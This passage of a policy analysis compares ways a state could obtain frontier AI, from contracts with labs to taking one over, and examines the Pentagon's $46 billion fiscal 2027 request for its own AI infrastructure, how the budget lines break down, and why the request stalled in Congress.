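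Of these objections, the mismatch between yearly budgets and multi-year construction seems the most serious for the United States. A government that has won the vote can change pay rules and buy priority for its orders, but more money doesn't fix the mismatch. Together, the objections suggest that a state programme would get less frontier AI for its money in the first years than a company would, though none of them shows that a state couldn't run one.

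### Buying, directing or taking over a lab

For a state, the cheapest alternative to building frontier AI is to buy access to it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The four contracts total at most $800 million, less than 2% of what the middle case would cost in one year.

The low price comes with less control for the state, because the company decides what to train and when to release it, and may restrict how customers use it. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits the company had set on military uses of its models. A government can switch suppliers after such a dispute, but that won't help if every lab sets the same limits.

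Directing a lab would give a government more control at a moderate cost. The government could pay the lab to train a version of a model for government use, or use the Defense Production Act to make the lab put government work first. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a tenth of its capacity for a year would cost about $5 billion before any profit. That is less than the Pentagon's $6 billion transfer limit, so a president might be able to pay for it without a new appropriation, if the work met the conditions for a transfer. It is unclear how far the act could force a company to train a model against its will, because officials have mostly used it to speed up deliveries of goods.

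Taking over a lab outright could cost more than building one. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. The leading labs are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while building one costs $224 billion over five years in the middle case. The president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without it.

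Buying a stake in a company is easier for a state than taking it over. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $1 billion for a Pentagon investment fund that could buy stakes in AI hardware firms. But a stake doesn't guarantee control, and researchers who disliked a forced takeover could leave for another lab.

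China's government has stronger tools. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and state bodies hold small "golden shares" in parts of some internet companies, which can give them a board seat. The government may therefore gain access to a private model at almost no visible cost. Most European governments can buy access but can't compel it, because apart from Mistral in France, the developers they would want to direct are mainly American or Chinese.

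Because of these alternatives, comparing budgets gives only limited information about a state's access to frontier AI. A government with a $4 billion AI research budget and a few contracts might use the same models as one that spent $45 billion a year developing its own. The comparison is more useful for judging independence, meaning what a state could still do if the companies refused to work with it or a foreign government cut it off. An inspector looking for state use of frontier AI would learn more from contracts, orders under emergency laws and transfers of trained models than from the research budget.

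## A test case: the Pentagon's $46 billion request for its own AI infrastructure

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46.0 billion to build its own AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, about what an in-house frontier programme would cost per year in the middle case. As of the start of December, Congress had granted none of it. All the money depended on a reconciliation bill that never passed, and there is no report of a vote on the AI infrastructure itself. The case is therefore better evidence about how to request such money than about whether legislators want a state-owned AI programme.

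### What the money was to buy

The Pentagon calls the programme Sovereign AI Infrastructure. According to the Department of War, it would include regional computing centres inside and outside the continental United States, and containers of computing equipment for forces in the field. The regional centres would support "a strategic training core and operations collocated with Combatant Commands", the headquarters that direct American forces in each part of the world. Some of the money would pay for computing capacity that contractors own and operate.

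The largest part is a plan called the AI Arsenal. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) describe it as building hardened data centres at several sites at the same time, all approved for handling secret intelligence. The Pentagon would then fill them with AI supercomputers and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models.

"Sovereign" here means the government owns the machines, which doesn't fit the contractor-owned part of the infrastructure. The department doesn't say how large that part is. If it is large, some of the $46 billion is rent for equipment that a company will also count as its own capital spending.

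The $46 billion request is 49 times the size of an earlier Pentagon deal for data-centre equipment. In November 2025 the Pentagon's network agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), signed a $931 million agreement with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, according to the Department of War's *DISA awards $931 million other transaction agreement for data center modernization* (2025).

### Where the different figures come from

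Press reports put the programme's size at $4.2 billion, nearly $30 billion or $46 billion. The annex to the Pentagon's mandatory request, which lists every budget line, shows how these figures are related.

| Part of the request | Budget title | Office | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | Procurement | Office of the Secretary of Defense | 29.5 |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Procurement | DISA | 4.2 |
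| Operating money for the same programme | Operation and maintenance | DISA | 12.3 |
| Total | – | – | 46.0 |

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* mistakes the second row for the whole programme. The mistake is easy to make because that row is the only procurement line with the programme's name. The $29.5 billion is in a line called "Major Equipment, OSD", so an analyst who searched the procurement table for "artificial intelligence" would find 9% of the $46 billion.

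DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covers only the first row. It also describes a new national security investment fund as part of the AI Arsenal money, but the fund is a separate $1.0 billion request in the same budget line, bringing the line's mandatory total to $30.5 billion.

Federal Budget IQ's *DISA’s Expanding Budget* puts the operating money at $12.4 billion rather than $12.3 billion, a smaller mismatch. Another $85 million in the annex for repairing DISA's facilities accounts for the difference. But Federal Budget IQ puts DISA's total mandatory money at $16.4 billion, about $0.2 billion less than the sum of its own two parts, and the annex doesn't explain that gap.

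The split between buildings and machines is a bigger problem. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti went through the same budget books in May. Its *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры* assigns $29.5 billion to supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion to building and upgrading data centres, and $4.2 billion to modular centres, cabling and encryption devices. That would put buildings at roughly a quarter of the total. But under the Pentagon's own justification, the $29.5 billion would pay for new data centres as well as the machines in them. Both large sums therefore include buildings, so nobody outside the department can work out how much would go on chips.

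None of the $46 billion is in the military construction budget, although much of it would pay for construction. This weakens one of the checks on secret programmes, because a data centre worth billions of dollars doesn't have to appear in the construction accounts.

The justification for the AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion also gives no quantities, unit prices or sites. It is one paragraph, titled "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development". The same book breaks down a much smaller purchase, $37.1 million for data on F-35 spare parts, into two units at $18.6 million each.

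The budget book also gives no schedule. It projects regular funding for the budget line of $135 million to $438 million a year through fiscal 2031, which would hardly keep such a fleet of chips up to date. The Pentagon may have planned to request replacements later or pay for them from another budget line.

### About a gigawatt, or three weeks of capex

Dividing the request by the price of a gigawatt gives a rough estimate of how many gigawatts it could buy. The table uses the same three prices as the estimate for an in-house programme.

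| Gigawatts, by price per gigawatt | $40 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request ($46.0 billion) | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Procurement only ($33.7 billion) | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| AI Arsenal only ($29.5 billion) | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The estimate in the first row is probably too high, because part of the operating money would go to secure rooms and repairs at existing sites, and hardened buildings presumably cost more than commercial ones. A reasonable guess is between 0.5 and 1 gigawatt, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

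The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, or $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would take 23 days to spend as much as the Pentagon's $46 billion request. At their 2025 rate, it would have taken 40 days. Probably 75% of their 2026 capex is for AI, and counting only that share, it would take 31 days.

The Pentagon could take several years to spend the money, though. If it spread the $46 billion evenly over four years, about as long as the 2025 reconciliation law allowed, each year's $11.5 billion would equal about six days of the companies' current capital spending.

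The Pentagon may not be able to spend the money well. The $12.3 billion of AI operating money alone is about twice the $6.2 billion of regular funding that DISA requested for all its work in fiscal 2027. The budget line that includes the AI Arsenal would grow from $2.1 billion to $30.7 billion in one year.

### Training models or running them

The phrase "strategic training core" is the best evidence that the Pentagon meant to train models. Another sign is that the AI Arsenal belongs to the department's research and engineering office, which would be an unusual place for a programme that only ran finished software.

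But training can mean building a frontier model from scratch on a large part of the internet, as labs do. An agency can also train a finished model a little further on secret reports, which needs far less computing. In its description of the $46 billion, the Pentagon doesn't mention a frontier model or say which kind of training the core is for.

Most of the other details suggest that the infrastructure is for running models rather than training them. Computing centres next to military headquarters and containers in the field are useful for answering questions quickly, while a large training run needs many chips in one place. DefenseScoop reported that the request came as the Pentagon was hurrying to integrate commercial models into its operations. An official told the publication that the AI Arsenal was "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure to maximize federal buying power",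 and said it would support the growth and use of AI across the federal government. The official was arguing for buying in bulk and owning the machines, and did not specify who would make the models.

White House policy that summer was also about using AI. Lackey describes two directives from early June in which the president told the government and its security agencies to adopt AI faster. They came after the budget request, so they are only indirect evidence of what the Pentagon intended.

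The request also has no budget line for researchers, though even the low estimate for a frontier programme is 1,000 staff. The separate $500 million for AI projects was mainly for automating existing work.

Still, the machines would give the government the option of training its own model later without waiting for new buildings. If half of a 0.92-gigawatt fleet went into the training core, that would be 460 megawatts, about half of what OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025. The leading labs would be far ahead of that by the time the sites opened. On balance, the documents describe a fleet for running and adapting models made by others, with some capacity that the Pentagon could also use for training.

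### From April to December

Senior Republicans doubted the funding plan within two months. Congress had already passed two reconciliation laws in this presidential term, and the $350 billion for defence needed a third. On 9 June, *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported that Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, who leads the Senate's appropriations committee, both doubted that a third would pass. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) named shipbuilding, munitions and the Golden Dome missile-defence system as the programmes that relied on reconciliation. It didn't list AI infrastructure, although that request was larger than the one for Golden Dome.

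The Pentagon itself didn't push the AI money very hard in public. *Pentagon says it needs $67B in supplemental funding* (Guldogan, 2026) lists the purposes its spokesman gave for the $350 billion in late June as Golden Dome, critical minerals, munitions and better living conditions for troops. The emergency war request that the White House sent Congress the same week was another chance to ask for AI money, but the closest item Lackey found in it was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details.

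The House settled on a much smaller sum. In July, House Republicans had a $95 billion framework with $73 billion for defence and intelligence, according to *Mike Rogers supports reconciliation package to fund the military* (Yaffee, 2026). By October, the House had passed a budget resolution with $60 billion for defence, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts (MeriTalk, 2026). The $13 billion difference may be the intelligence money, or the plan may have shrunk. The resolution sets amounts for a later bill but doesn't grant any money itself, and the Senate hadn't acted on it.

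Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth kept asking for the full amount. On 14 October he called $350 billion a minimum and said roughly $50 billion of it was for autonomous and robotic systems. That figure is close to the $46 billion for AI infrastructure, but it must refer mainly to the separate drone programme. Pentagon officials were already preparing for less and acknowledged that some items might have to move into the regular budget or wait until fiscal 2028.

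After the November elections the Republicans had only a few weeks left in control of Congress. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", though about $100 billion might pass (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). Even that smaller bill would have gone to cover the shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). On 18 November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it was still an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations panel, saw no way to pass any such bill (Defense Daily, *No Path To Defense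 Reconciliation, Including GOP’s $350 Billion, Coons Says*).

By 5 December the White House wasn't considering reconciliation for the next year either. That left the exceptions it wanted in the next stopgap funding bill. Defense Daily's headline about them mentions munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome.

### What the Senate committee rescued

The Senate committee's defence bill offered the best remaining chance of funding the AI request. Released in November, it moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into regular appropriations. The table compares the main parts of the mandatory request with the additions that MeriTalk lists. Some of the munitions money may already have been in the regular request, so the first row is an upper limit.

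| Part of the mandatory request | Requested, $ billion | Added by the Senate committee, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 47.0 | up to 47.2 | up to 100% |
| Golden Dome | 17.1 | 9.0 | 53% |
| Space networks and aircraft tracking | 11.7 | 5.3 | 45% |
| Drones and defences against them | 53.6 | 5.0 | 9% |
| AI infrastructure | 46.0 | none reported | 0% |

The additions come to as much as $66.5 billion. If all of that was moved money, only about $2.5 billion would be left for everything else in the request, including minerals, barracks and fighter jets. More could be left if part of the munitions money wasn't new, but MeriTalk mentions no AI infrastructure. The bill therefore probably contains little or none of the $46 billion.

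The House committee's bill gave DISA all the regular funding the agency had asked for, according to Federal Budget IQ, but the regular request included none of the AI infrastructure.

### A refusal of the method

The objections on record are about how the Pentagon asked for the money. House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". They argued that purchases the Pentagon makes every year belong in yearly bills, because reconciliation has its own timetable and lets other committees decide. The Pentagon answered that reconciliation suits large one-time investments.

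An AI data centre's building is a one-time investment, but the chips inside need replacing every few years. If one reconciliation law funded the first chips, replacing them would require regular appropriations from the committees that the law had bypassed.

The request for the data centres failed along with the other $300 billion, much of which was for things Congress plainly likes, such as missiles. None of the legislators quoted here spoke against the data centres, so the outcome does not show that Congress refused to pay for a state-owned AI programme.

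The Senate committee's choices are slightly better evidence about the purpose. It had to pick from the list, and it seems to have picked almost all the munitions items and none of the AI infrastructure. But it was choosing during a war that had used up missiles, and it had more detailed information about the missile requests. The Pentagon asked for $6.1 billion for 1,429 Patriot interceptors, so a senator who wanted to save money could fund 1,000 of them. The AI Arsenal request didn't include a quantity that could be reduced in the same way.

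The problem seems to have been where the money was requested, not the amount. The White House left the AI infrastructure out of its $1.1 trillion request for regular defence money, and Federal Budget IQ had warned that asking outside the yearly process greatly raised the risk of getting little or nothing. The $46 billion is about 4% of the committee's $1.07 trillion bill, and the committee moved one and a half times as much in a single draft.

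This case doesn't show whether the Pentagon would give up weapons for computing, because the White House requested the $46 billion on top of a full weapons budget. It also doesn't show how Congress would treat a frontier training programme, because it isn't clear that the Pentagon proposed one. The fiscal 2028 budget could be a better test. If the Pentagon moves the data centres into its regular request, with sites and quantities, and Congress removes them, Congress would be much closer to rejecting the purpose of the spending.
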